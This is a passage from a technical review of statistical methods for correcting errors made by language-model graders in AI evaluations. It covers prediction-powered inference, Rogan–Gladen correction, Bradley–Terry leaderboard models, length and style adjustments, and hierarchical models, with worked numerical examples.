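| Gemini 3 Flash, 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1, 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, 40% | 61% | 75% |

With the first two graders, the raw order was nearly always wrong and correction helped. GPT-4.1 already ranked the systems well, so correction from a small calibration set mostly added noise. A larger set made correction worthwhile again, although the 75% was still below what raw grades had achieved on the larger test set. The closest systems were about 6 points apart in their true win rates. In a related experiment with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the corrected 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so even a sound correction will often leave systems this close in the wrong order.

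### Known weaknesses

The variance formula has J² in its denominator, so corrected scores are very uncertain when the grader is weak. A J of 0.7 roughly doubles the variance from sampling, a J of 0.4 multiplies it by about six, and a J of 0.2 multiplies it by 25. More test answers can offset this increase in the formula's first term, but only more human labels reduce the two calibration terms.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, saw the effect in human votes on Claude Opus 4 against three rival systems. They had only 41 to 49 calibration labels per pair, and the graders' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The corrected 90% intervals always contained the true win rate, but they averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide, much wider than PPI's. In simulations with 20 human labels, the corrected scores were also noticeably biased, but the wide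 intervals are the more lasting problem. Lee and colleagues' approximation suggests that, for a grader that is right 60% of the time on both kinds of answer, the bias becomes smaller than the raw score's after about 30 labels.

Corrected scores can also be below 0 or above 1. The corrected score is negative whenever the raw score is smaller than 1 − q̂0, which is 10% in the running example. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a grader that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the researchers estimated specificity from only three labelled titles that were not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

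Edwards and colleagues explain that a negative estimate means the error rates are incompatible with the observed score. The calibration set may be too small, or it may not represent the test answers. An online calculator from Ausvet displays "<0" for negative estimates, which alerts the user to the conflict. Lee and colleagues' code instead sets them to zero, which can hide a difference between systems. With an estimated specificity of 0.9, for example, raw scores of 6% and 8% would both become zero.

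Intervals are also least reliable when the true rate is low and the specificity is uncertain. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in surveys from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people had been infected and many positive tests could have been false. They warn that large-sample formulas may be invalid in such cases, and so may the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Safety tests with few harmful answers have the same problem.

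Finally, correction can increase the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Fiedler reports that Matthias Greiner showed this in 2003 with an approximation and simulations. In the running example, the grader's two kinds of mistake cancel at a true rate of one third, so the raw score has no bias there. With 1,000 test and 400 calibration answers, the raw score is closer to the truth on average than the corrected score for true rates between about 24% and 43%. At A's true rate of 10%, however, correction reduces the typical error from 7.1 points to 3.2.

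At this test size, the raw difference between A and B is slightly more accurate than the corrected one. The raw difference has a bias of 1.5 points and an unpaired standard error of 1.7, which combine to give a typical error of 2.3 points. After correction with shared calibration, the typical error is 2.5 points. With 10,000 test answers per system and the same calibration set, the typical error is 1.6 points for the raw difference and 0.8 for the corrected one.

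## The view that the grader should supplement human labels

For system A in the running example, 400 human labels gave a more precise estimate on their own than when used to correct the grader. But the grader's labels on A's other answers still carry some information about how many are harmful. An evaluator can therefore start from the human labels, which give an unbiased estimate if they cover a random sample of answers, and use the grader only to make that estimate more precise.

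The best-known method of this kind is prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists with a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. Its confidence intervals need no assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. *AutoEval Done Right* applied the method to AI evaluation, including comparisons of language models on Chatbot Arena. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt trace an essentially equivalent method back to a 2018 paper on evaluating language systems. That paper found that the automatic metrics of the time improved data efficiency by only about 10%.

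### The basic estimate

Suppose the evaluator runs the grader on all 1,000 of A's answers, then draws 200 of them at random for people to label. On average, 20 of the 200 are harmful. The grader flags 16 of these and 18 harmless answers, or 34 in total. The human rate is 10% and the grader's rate is 17%, so the average human-minus-grader gap is −7 points. The evaluator adds this gap to the grader's rate on the other 800 answers, which is also 17% on average, and gets 10%. In symbols,

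θ̂ = f̄_rest + (Ȳ_lab − f̄_lab),

where Ȳ_lab and f̄_lab are the average human label and average grade on the labelled answers, and f̄_rest is the average grade on the rest. Because the labelled answers are a random sample, f̄_rest and f̄_lab have the same expected value. They cancel on average and leave the expected human label.

The formula doesn't use the grader's sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether the grader is too strict with long answers or too lenient with polite ones, because the average effect of any such bias appears in the labelled sample and the formula removes it.

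However, being unbiased doesn't make the estimate precise. Its variance is

Var(θ̂) = Var(f) / (N − N_lab) + Var(Y − f) / N_lab,

where N is the number of graded answers and N_lab the number with human labels. For A, this gives a standard error of 2.6 points, whereas the 200 human labels alone would give 2.1. The basic method takes every grade at face value, and this grader's many false flags add more variation than its correct flags remove.

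### Choosing how much weight to give the grader

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this problem by adding a weight λ:

θ̂_λ = Ȳ_lab + λ(f̄_rest − f̄_lab).

The estimate now starts from the human average. If the grader flags fewer of the labelled answers than of the rest, the labelled sample probably contains too few harmful answers by chance, so the formula raises the estimate. The weight determines by how much. Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 leaves the human average alone. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and its variance is smallest at

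λ* = (1 − N_lab/N) · Cov(Y, f) / Var(f).

If a grader is useless, the answers it flags are harmful just as often as the others. The covariance between its grades and the human labels is then zero, so λ* is zero and the estimate is the human average. With yes-or-no labels, the covariance equals θ(1 − θ)J, so it is zero exactly when Youden's J is 0. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so it is undefined in that case. A grader that does worse than chance gets a negative weight, which in effect reverses its labels and still uses some of their information.

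For A, λ* is 0.36 and the standard error is 1.8 points. PPI++ also does better with the previous section's budget, a random sample of 400 human labels plus 1,000 graded answers. Its standard error is 1.3 points, compared with 1.5 for the human labels alone and 2.8 for Rogan–Gladen.

The weight λ is itself a fitted component, because the evaluator estimates it from the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that in large samples the resulting estimate is as precise as it would be with the ideal λ, and at least as precise as the human average. An error in λ matters little because the variance is nearly flat around its minimum. Using 0.2 or 0.5 for A instead of 0.36 would raise the standard error only from 1.8 to 1.9 points. By contrast, an error in the estimated specificity directly biases a Rogan–Gladen estimate.

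Chen and colleagues proved that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise in large samples as any method can be without further assumptions. A maximum-likelihood fit of the true rate, sensitivity and specificity together is equally precise. Rogan–Gladen is less precise than even the basic method unless the grader is perfect, partly because it uses the human labels only to estimate error rates and not to measure how many of the sampled answers people marked as harmful. These proofs assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test. Rogan–Gladen doesn't need that assumption, so it can reuse old labels.

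A single weight may be too crude for rating scales. Chen and colleagues simulated a grader whose ratings of 1, 2 and 3 corresponded to average human scores of 1, 2 and some number between 3 and 9. PPI++ intervals kept their coverage but were wider than necessary when the human scores didn't rise in equal steps. Estimating the average human score separately for each rating gave narrower intervals.

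### The difference between two systems

To compare A and B on the same requests, the evaluator applies the same formula to differences. Let D be the human label on B's answer minus the human label on A's answer to the same request, and F the corresponding difference in grades. Then

Δ̂ = D̄_lab + λ(F̄_rest − F̄_lab).

People must label both systems' answers to each sampled request. If they do this for 200 of the 1,000 requests, human labels alone give the 5-point gap a standard error of 2.5 points. PPI++ reduces it to 2.3 if the grader's mistakes on the two answers are independent, and the 95% interval narrows from 0.1–9.9 points to 0.6–9.4 points. If people labelled A's answers to one set of 200 requests and B's answers to a different set, the standard error would be about 2.7, so labelling both systems' answers to the same requests helps more here than using the grader.

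The method also removes bias that favours one system. In an earlier example, A and B were equally harmful, but the grader flagged 5% more of B's harmless answers, which produced a raw gap of 4.5 points. On the labelled requests, the grades would on average show the same spurious gap and the human labels would show none, so the grader's terms cancel. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ kept close to 95% coverage even as the grader's accuracy on the two systems diverged.

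Because each system needs its own human labels, comparing ten systems on 200 sampled requests takes 2,000 labels, and each new system adds 200 more.

### How many human labels a grader is worth

The usefulness of a grader depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its grades and the human labels. The estimate from PPI++ is as precise as a simple average of

N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N))

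human labels, which is the effective sample size. With 200 labels, 1,000 graded answers and a ρ² of 0.5, it is about 333. The table shows how it changes with ρ².

| ρ² | Effective labels, 1,000 graded answers | Effective labels, unlimited graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 238 | 250 |
| 0.4 | 294 | 333 |
| 0.5 | 333 | 400 |
| 0.6 | 385 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 556 | 1,000 |

Extra grading cannot raise the limits in the right-hand column. Under the equivalent planning rule in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of human labels needed for a given statistical power falls by about ρ² × 100%. A study that would need 500 labels without a grader needs about 300 with one whose ρ² is 0.4.

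Arawjo recommends using a grader only if ρ² reaches about 0.4, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6. At that level, the average gain in simulations was 1.57 times the human labels, and the smallest was 1.36 times. Below a ρ² of 0.2, or a kappa of about 0.43, the gain can be as small as 6%, which hardly justifies the effort. Here ρ is the ordinary correlation if the test compares averages, and the rank correlation if the test is based on ranks.

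The running example's grader falls between those thresholds. Its ρ² is 0.31 on A's answers, so 200 labels give the precision of 267. For the paired difference between A and B, ρ² is only 0.24, because subtraction combines the mistakes in two grades and removes some of the true variation the systems share. An evaluator planning a comparison should therefore estimate ρ² from the differences, since the figure for a single system may be too high.

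The same grader also becomes less useful as harmful answers become rarer. With sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.9, ρ² is 0.49 when half the answers are harmful but only 0.05 when 1% are, because nearly all flags are false at that rate. In the 1% case, 200 human labels plus 1,000 grades are about as informative as 208 human labels alone. So in many safety tests, the method would protect the evaluator from the grader's bias without saving much human work.

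High agreement doesn't guarantee a useful grader either. Suppose 5% of answers are harmful and a grader flags 5% at random. It agrees with people on 90.5% of answers and has no average bias, but its ρ² is zero. Dorner and colleagues proved that such cases exist at every level of agreement from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

### Evidence from simulations and human votes

In their test on human votes about Claude Opus 4, Chen and colleagues treated a random 10% of the votes as labelled, used GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 as the grader, and repeated the split 1,000 times. The average widths of the 90% intervals were:

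| Method | Average width, percentage points |
|---|---|
| PPI++ and two equally efficient methods | 27 to 30 |
| Basic PPI | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

The PPI++ intervals contained the true win rate about 90% of the time, as intended. Intervals from the raw grades never contained it when GPT-4o mini graded the contest with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or when either grader graded the contest with Qwen3-235B.

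This is strong evidence for choosing PPI++ over Rogan–Gladen when the labels are a random sample, but weak evidence that the graders helped. Under the standard formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone give a 90% interval roughly 24 to 26 points wide, which is no wider than the PPI++ intervals. The graders' error rates imply a ρ² of only about 0.02 to 0.22, so adding their grades could hardly have improved on the human votes alone. Most of PPI++'s advantage over Rogan–Gladen came from giving the grades little weight.

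Arawjo extended the correction from averages to nine standard hypothesis tests, including t-tests, analysis of variance and rank tests. Rank tests needed extra work because PPI corrects item-by-item averages, whereas an item's rank depends on every other item in the sample. For the Mann–Whitney test, for example, Arawjo replaced the ranks with the probability that a randomly chosen item from one group scores higher than one from the other, which PPI can correct.

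All nine corrected tests kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5% in the 2,046 simulated scenarios where tests on raw grades had produced so many false positives. Arawjo then tested the complete software package, which chooses a method automatically, on 717,600 simulated datasets with between 2 and 10 conditions, and false positives remained under control. With three conditions, the corrected tests detected real differences about 9 percentage points more often on average than tests on the human labels alone.

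The correction can also recover an effect hidden by the grader's errors, even if nobody knows what causes them. In Arawjo's plain-writing example, length was the problem and the true gain was 1.5 points. Raw grades for 60 items put the plainer version 0.08 points behind, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. After people labelled 15 items in each version, the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

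### The need for a random sample

These guarantees fail if evaluators label whatever answers are convenient or look interesting. Suppose people label 100 of the 170 answers that the grader flagged for A and 100 of the 830 that it didn't. Flagged answers now make up half the labelled sample instead of 17%, and the average human-minus-grader gap is −25.3 points instead of −7. The grader flagged only 70 (8.8%) of the 800 unlabelled answers, so the basic formula would put A's harmful rate at −16.5%.

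The evaluator can correct this because the selection probabilities are known. Weighting the gap among flagged answers by 17% and the gap among the rest by 83% restores the average gap to −7 points. Adding this to the grader's rate of 17% on all 1,000 answers gives 10%. The oversampling also reduces the standard error from 1.8 points to about 1.6, because more of the human labels go to the answers where the grader errs most. This correction is much harder when nobody recorded how people chose the answers. Arawjo found that tests on paired data were most robust to mild departures from random sampling, but still advises researchers to disclose them.

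Any tuning of the grader must also use separate data. If a developer adjusts the grading prompt until it matches the labelled answers, the gap between grader and human labels on those answers will understate the gap on the rest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) treats this separation as a condition for validity, although *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes how to train a grader and correct it with the same labels.

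The human labels must be accurate too, since the method treats them as the truth. Where crowdworkers and experts disagree, Dorner and colleagues suggest treating the crowdworkers as another imperfect grader and correcting their labels with a small sample of expert labels.

### Very small samples

The guarantee that PPI++ is never worse than human labels alone holds only in large samples. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Auto-Evaluation with Few Labels through Post-hoc Regression*, tested it on a collection of more than 50,000 language-model answers that people had labelled as refusals or not. For each sample size, they drew a small labelled set and 1,000 graded answers, estimated the refusal rate, and repeated this 350 times. Across the whole collection, PPI++ was more accurate than the average of the human labels alone. Among individual language models, it reduced the average error by about 30%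 for one and increased it by as much as 20% for another.

The problem is the estimate of λ, the slope of a regression of human labels on grades. With few labels, the estimate can be far from the true slope, especially when the grader gives nearly every answer the same label and the denominator, Var(f), is small. Eyre and Madras add a positive constant to that denominator, as in ridge regression, which shrinks the estimate towards zero. In the case where PPI++ had done worse than human labels alone, this version did about 10% better than them. Arawjo's tests also shrink the estimate of λ. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation* instead uses information from related tasks when each has only a handful of labels.

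Arawjo's software reports no corrected results below 15 labels per condition, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. Rare outcomes need many more labels. If 10% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 15 contains no harmful answers about 21% of the time. The estimated covariance and weight are then both zero, so PPI++ estimates a harmful rate of 0%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. If 1% of answers are harmful, the same thing happens in 74% of samples of 30 and 13% of samples of 200.

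Perfect agreement in a small sample is similarly misleading, because the correction then assumes the grader makes no errors. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items to each condition, with the grader making the smallest possible mistake on each, in opposite directions. This leaves the estimated bias at zero but allows for some uncertainty about it.

### A limit on the savings at the frontier

Evaluators most want to save human labels when they test a new and very capable system, but the available grader is often weaker than such a system. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the grader agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system gives good answers, then ρ² is at most 0.5. No unbiased method that uses a random sample of labels and yes-or-no grades can then more than double the effective number of human labels.

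For example, suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly and a grader judges 90% of those answers correctly. In 1,000 answers, the system and the grader each make 100 mistakes. In the most favourable case, the grader catches all 100 of the system's failures, and its own mistakes are all correct answers that it marks as wrong. Half of the 200 answers it rejects are then correct. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, so even unlimited grading would multiply the effective number of labels by only 1.8.

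The condition compares two percentages, so it can hold even when the grader is the more capable model. In a safety test, the system's percentage is its share of harmless answers. If that is 99%, the limit applies unless the grader is right about more than 99% of answers, however good it is at other tasks. The running example also meets the condition, since A's answers are harmless 90% of the time and the grader is right about them 89% of the time.

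Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings on real data. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On the conversation test MT-Bench, the gain with GPT-4 as the grader came close to two for some systems but never reached it. Asking the grader for a probability instead of a yes-or-no label helped, but the gain was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the proof applies equally to new ones.

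There are ways around the limit. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, and developers can sometimes train a specialist grader with plentiful data. If a grader makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four. Splitting the answers into groups and sampling from each could also help, although in Dorner and colleagues' experiments this rarely gained more than a factor of two over ordinary sampling from the same groups.

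Giving up the human labels would be even riskier. Suppose a model grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each system's answers with its own. If every system correctly answers every question the grader gets right, plus some others, the raw scores rank the systems in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. Each additional correct answer differs from the grader's, so the grader marks it wrong.

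### Variables generated by machine learning in economics

Economists who use trained models to turn text and other raw material into variables for statistical analysis have developed similar corrections. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that anyone who uses a language model to measure an economic concept must combine its outputs with a small validation sample. Without one, they warn, apparently harmless choices of model and prompt can lead to very different estimates.

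PPI removes much of this dependence. Two evaluators who use different graders but properly sample their human labels estimate the same human rate, and the better grader only narrows the interval. Trying many graders and reporting the most flattering result would still be data mining. For pure prediction tasks, Ludwig and colleagues instead require that the language model's training data not overlap with the researcher's sample.

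Grading errors have a different effect when a developer uses machine-generated labels to explain an outcome instead of averaging them. Suppose a harmful answer makes users 20 percentage points more likely to end a conversation, and a developer estimates this effect with the grader's labels on A's answers. About 47% of the flagged answers are harmful, compared with 2% of the others. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to what users do, the estimate will be about 9 points, only 45% of the true effect. That 45% is Cov(Y, f) / Var(f), the same ratio that determines λ in PPI++.

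Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, show that treating such variables as ordinary data gives biased estimates and invalid confidence intervals. They propose two remedies. One estimates the bias, subtracts it and adjusts the interval. The other estimates the hidden variables and the regression together, so the result reflects uncertainty about the variables. Both depend on a model of how the errors arise, which makes them closer to Rogan–Gladen than to PPI. They are therefore most attractive when a random sample of human labels is unavailable and the researcher has good reason to trust the error model.

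## The view that graders and systems should be modelled together

The last of the economists' remedies is to estimate hidden variables and a regression together, and people who evaluate AI systems can do something similar. They write one statistical model that includes the quality of every system, the reliability of every grader and any bias they suspect, and fit all of it to the grades at once. Such a model can give better graders more weight, rank systems that were never compared directly, and account for the uncertainty in each part in the final comparison. Some versions need no human labels, which saves money but limits what they can establish.

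### Turning wins into scores

Many of these models extend one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It applies when a judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Each system i has a score s_i, and the chance that i beats j depends only on the difference:

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose a grader compares A's and B's answers to 1,000 prompts and prefers A's 600 times. The best-fitting difference is the log-odds of winning, ln(600/400) = 0.405. Its standard error is 1/√(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.065, so the 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 0.53, which corresponds to win rates between 57% and 63%.

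The model becomes useful when there is a third system, because with two it only restates the win rate. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A's score exceeds C's by 0.81, and the model predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This prediction assumes that one number describes each system, so it fails if, for example, C is unusually good at whatever A does badly.

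Public leaderboards usually multiply the scores by about 174 to match the Elo scale from chess, on which A's lead over B would be 70 points. The best-known of these leaderboards uses LMArena's *Arena-Rank* software. In an example included with the software, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,124 (95% interval 1,118 to 1,131) and Grok 4 scores 1,093 (1,078 to 1,108). The intervals don't overlap, but a 31-point lead means Gemini 2.5 Pro would win only about 54% of the time against Grok 4.

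### Giving each grader its own reliability

The ordinary model treats every grader as equally perceptive. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a reliability γ_k for each grader k:

P(grader k prefers i to j) = σ(γ_k (s_i − s_j)).

A grader with a large γ nearly always picks the system with the higher score, and one with a γ near zero picks almost at random. Doubling every score and halving every γ would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the method fixes the scale by making the scores sum to zero and the γs multiply to one.

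Suppose A's true lead over B is 0.405, and two graders with reliabilities of 2 and 0.5 each judge half the comparisons. The first prefers A 69% of the time and the second 55%. The ordinary model, fitted to the pooled rate of 62%, estimates a lead of 0.495. With 1,000 comparisons, its 95% interval would contain the true lead about 72% of the time. With 10,000, that would fall below 1%, because more comparisons narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

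Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that ranged from 10 systems and 5 graders to 100 systems and 20 graders. For each setting they generated 500 datasets, fitted both models and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true scores. The judge-aware intervals stayed close to 95% coverage. The ordinary model's coverage was too low and fell further as the number of comparisons grew.

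The simulated graders behaved exactly as the judge-aware model assumes, so the result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real graders behave this way. The result also concerns the systems' scores, and wrong scores can still give the right ranking. Xu and colleagues spread the graders almost evenly over the pairs of systems, so a better system has more expected wins. With enough data, the ordinary model would therefore still rank the systems correctly.

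Uneven assignments are more dangerous because they can reverse a ranking. Suppose A leads B by 0.4 and C leads B by 0.3, but the unreliable grader judges A against B while the reliable one judges C against B. A wins 55% of its comparisons and C wins 65%, so the ordinary model wrongly ranks C above A.

The gains are harder to assess on real data. Xu and colleagues had ten graders judge answers from Chatbot Arena. The judge-aware ranking had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 for the ordinary model. It moved GPT-4 from third place to first, ahead of two Claude models. But its top three scores were within 0.03 of one another, and each had an interval more than 0.4 wide, so the new order is weak evidence about which system was best.

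In another test, with 45 systems and 18 graders, the average interval narrowed from 0.211 to 0.185. Xu and colleagues count this as a gain in precision. However, the judge-aware fit also reduced the distance between the best and worst systems' scores from 2.21 to 1.84. Relative to that distance, the new intervals are slightly wider. The stronger argument for the method is that it can prevent unreliable graders from distorting the scores.

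### Removing the effect of length

A reliability term handles graders that are noisy, but not graders that all prefer long answers. For that, the evaluator needs a term for the bias itself. The best-known example is a correction to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a grader compares each system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline system. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both systems' answers were equally long. They modelled the grader's preference for system m over baseline b on instruction x as

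P(m preferred) = σ( s_m − s_b + φ·tanh(ΔL / sd(ΔL)) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·d_x ).

Here ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and φ measures how strongly length affects the grader's choice. The tanh function levels off, so making an already long answer longer adds little to the length term. The last term allows for the difficulty d_x of each instruction, which may affect the two systems differently. After fitting the model, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted preferences over all instructions.

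Before the correction, telling a system to be brief or detailed greatly changed its score. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail. After the correction, those figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, which wrote shorter answers than the baseline, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 systems, although a test of that improvement gave a p-value of 0.07.

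The correction can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues truncated most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the resulting losses to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% before correction to 25.9% after it. A penalty that keeps φ small reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, so the exploit still partly worked.

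A fitted length term also adds uncertainty. In the earlier example, A has a 60% win rate over B, a log-odds of 0.405. If the length term accounts for 0.3 of that because A writes longer answers, A would win about 53% of the time at equal length. The 95% interval runs from 49% to 56% if the evaluator treats the 0.3 as exact, and from 47% to 58% if the 0.3 has a standard error of 0.1. West's variance formula describes this kind of added uncertainty in economic forecasts.

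### Style adjustments on public leaderboards

People also reward length and formatting, so Chatbot Arena adopted a similar adjustment for human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, first published by LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, add style features to the Bradley–Terry regression:

P(left answer wins) = σ( s_left − s_right + Σ_f c_f z_f ).

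Each z_f is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length or the number of headers, bold phrases or lists), and each c_f is a fitted coefficient. For length, z is the difference divided by the sum, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. The same coefficients apply to every system, whereas AlpacaEval estimates φ separately for each.

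Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading systems of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also adjusts for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds.

The site is now called Arena, and its methods keep changing. It was still publishing style-adjusted text rankings after May 2026. That month a user, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the accompanying dataset lacked the newly listed Gemini 3.5 Flash. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary model by default in August 2025 because style affects votes differently there, so a coefficient estimated on one kind of task may be wrong for another. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes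 a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for style.

In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left and systems from the organisation whose system had written the earlier replies. Its regression now includes a term for each bias. A position term is standard in models of sports results, where *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) calls it "home advantage".

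The position term is safer to adjust for than the organisation term. If Arena assigns positions at random, position is unrelated to quality, so removing its effect doesn't remove any real quality. But an answer that fits well with the earlier replies may serve the user better, in which case adjusting for organisation removes some real quality.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, states that reweighting keeps scores unbiased no matter how often each system appears. Reweighting corrects for uneven sampling, but not for any shared preference among voters for long answers.

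### Hierarchical models

An evaluation often has too little data to estimate every grader, question and system separately. A hierarchical model treats the graders as members of a group and estimates how much that group varies. It then moves each grader's estimate towards the group average, most of all for graders with little data. Suppose graders' leniency varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and single grades vary by 1.5 points around each grader's own average. A grader who scores ten answers an average of 1 point too generously gets an estimated leniency of 0.53 points. If the average excess is the same over 100 answers, the estimate rises to 0.92 points.

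Many evaluators fit these models with Bayesian methods. They state a prior distribution for each unknown quantity before seeing the grades, then update it to a posterior, which gives the probability that A is better than B. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) used this approach to compare two classifiers across many datasets. Its model also gives the probability that two accuracies are practically equivalent, which an ordinary significance test does not. *LearnLM* (2024), on Google's work to improve Gemini for teaching, used hierarchical regressions because each expert rated each system several times and those ratings weren't independent.

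*Skewed Score* (2025) extends the method to learned graders, using HiBayES, an open-source package associated with the UK AI Security Institute. A simple model of this kind might be

grade = system quality + grader leniency + self-bias + β·length + question difficulty + noise,

where self-bias applies only when a grader marks its own answers. *Skewed Score* demonstrates such models on simulated data. It therefore shows what they can recover when their assumptions hold, but not how large the biases are in practice.

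Some of Dubois and colleagues' figures show why leniency and self-bias need separate terms. Mistral Large's length-controlled win rate was 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the grader and 45.5% when Mistral Large graded itself, a difference of 12.8 points. Mistral Large also gave three other systems win rates that were 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo gave them, about 7 points on average. That leaves roughly 6 points that might be self-bias, though this is a rough estimate because the increases for the other three systems varied so much.

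Separating self-bias from quality can also require an assumption that determines which system wins. Suppose A's grader scores A 1.0 points above B, and B's grader scores A 0.2 points below B. If each grader favours its own system by the same amount, A is better by 0.4. If only A's grader is biased, B is better by 0.2. Both explanations fit the four average grades perfectly. A third grader that favoured neither system would help.

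The NIST report on mixed models, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), applies hierarchical modelling to questions instead of graders. Its three benchmarks have known answers, so it can leave grader error aside. The fitted difficulties help reveal faulty questions, and the mixed models can separate inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. For example, language models scored about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but their results on one task were more consistent on each question and varied more between questions. NIST adds that evaluators can partly check the mixed models' assumptions against the data.

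Joint modelling does not require Bayesian methods, and Xu and colleagues use maximum likelihood. Arawjo also chose a non-Bayesian framework for the evaluation software, even though one of its recommendations for confidence intervals is a Bayesian method. A Bayesian interval reflects uncertainty in all of a model's terms, but its coverage can still be poor if the model omits an important bias.

The published analyses differ in how they handle the uncertainty of their fitted terms:

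| Analysis | Fitted terms | Is their uncertainty in the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Grader reliability | Yes |
| Dubois and colleagues | Length and question difficulty | No intervals given for corrected win rates |
| Arena, style-adjusted rankings | Style, position and organisation | Not specified |
| LearnLM | Variation between repeated ratings | Yes |
| Keller and colleagues | Question difficulty | Yes |

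In July 2025, Arena switched from calculating intervals by repeatedly resampling the votes to using a formula, and found that the two methods gave very similar results. Either method would include the uncertainty in the style coefficients if it treated them as unknowns alongside the scores. Arena says only that the intervals account for the reweighting.

### What grades alone cannot settle

Suppose that every grader gives system i a bonus b_i for something irrelevant, such as a confident tone. The judge-aware model becomes

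P(grader k prefers i to j) = σ( γ_k [ (s_i + b_i) − (s_j + b_j) ] ).

Quality and bonus appear only as a sum, so no number of grades can separate them. If A and B are equally good but the bonus raises A's log-odds of winning by 0.405, more grades will only narrow the model's uncertainty around a 60% win rate for A. Adding graders with the same preference doesn't correct this error.

Estimating reliability can even make the ranking worse. If four graders judge only by length and a fifth judges only by quality, and length and quality are unrelated across the systems, the four will agree with one another and the fitted ranking will follow length. The fifth will agree with that ranking about half the time, so the model will give it a reliability near zero and almost no weight, although it is the only grader that measures quality. Xu and colleagues warn that γ measures agreement with the fitted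 ranking, not correctness.

Their model also assumes that graders make independent errors, and they leave shared errors to future work. If 18 graders judge the same answers and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as two independent graders. An interval calculated as if their errors were independent would be about a third as wide as it should be.

Yes-or-no grades have the same problem. The running example's raw scores of 17% and 20.5% came from true harmful rates of 10% and 15%. But a grader with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.83 would produce the same scores if the true rates were 0% and 4.2%. Telling these explanations apart requires outside information about the grader.

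A length adjustment needs outside information too, because an answer may be longer for a good reason. Li and colleagues give the example of a worked explanation, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Arena similarly warns, for its *sentiment control*, that a positive tone may be associated with answer quality.

Suppose that, of the 0.3 that length contributed to A's lead, 0.2 comes from useful extra content and 0.1 from the grader's bias toward padding. The regression removes the whole 0.3 and puts A's win rate at 53%, while removing just the 0.1 would give 58%. Similarly, the remaining gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers could be length bias that the correction missed, or the concise answers could have left out something useful.

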